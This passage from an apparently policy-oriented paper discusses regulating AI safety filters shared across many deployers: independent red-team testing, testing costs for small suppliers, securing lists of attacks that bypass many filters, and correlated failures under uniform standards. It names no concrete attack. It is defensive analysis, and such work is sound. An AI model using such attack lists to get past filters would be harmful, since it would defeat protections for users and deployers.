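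Someone outside both teams could plant many kinds of known flaws in a test copy of the filter and see which ones the testers miss. Authorities could also choose testers who write their own attacks, use different judges, and have people grade a sample of the answers. These steps would expose the most obvious overlaps, but they wouldn't guarantee independence, because people and models may fail to come up with the same kinds of attack.

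### Cost, secrecy and uniform standards

Testing costs could reduce the number of suppliers. Suppose a yearly test costs $500,000 per filter, regardless of how many customers use it. A supplier with 1,000 customers would pay $500 per customer, while one with ten would pay $50,000 per customer and might leave the market. Public funding would avoid this, as would testing only the filters that many deployers use. The second option would leave small suppliers' filters untested, but a failure in one of them would affect fewer products.

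A successful pool test produces a list of attacks that work on many products, which would be useful to attackers. An authority that kept such a list would need strong security, because one leak could do more harm than if the attacks had been discovered separately. The authority could keep the full list offline and send each supplier only the attacks that work on its product. It could tell deployers that a flaw exists, how serious it is and when to expect a repair, without showing them the attack.

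Uniform standards could also make products more alike. If every filter has to pass the same published test, suppliers will train their filters on similar examples and may neglect the same harms. Official approval could have a similar effect if cautious banks all choose the filter that supervisors know best. The finance industry prefers flexible rules, though for other reasons. In its response to the FSB's draft practices, the Global Financial Markets Association asks that they not become "prescriptive supervisory expectations" and that firms be able to use their existing risk controls (GFMA, 2026). Flexible rules would allow firms to use different safeguards, but every firm could still choose the same one.

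Authorities could keep part of each test secret and change that part often, so suppliers can't train for it. They could also limit the share of harmful messages that gets past every major product at once, and let suppliers decide how to meet the limit. This would address joint failure directly, but it would be hard to enforce because if two filters miss the same messages, either supplier could fix the problem, and each would prefer that the other pay for it.
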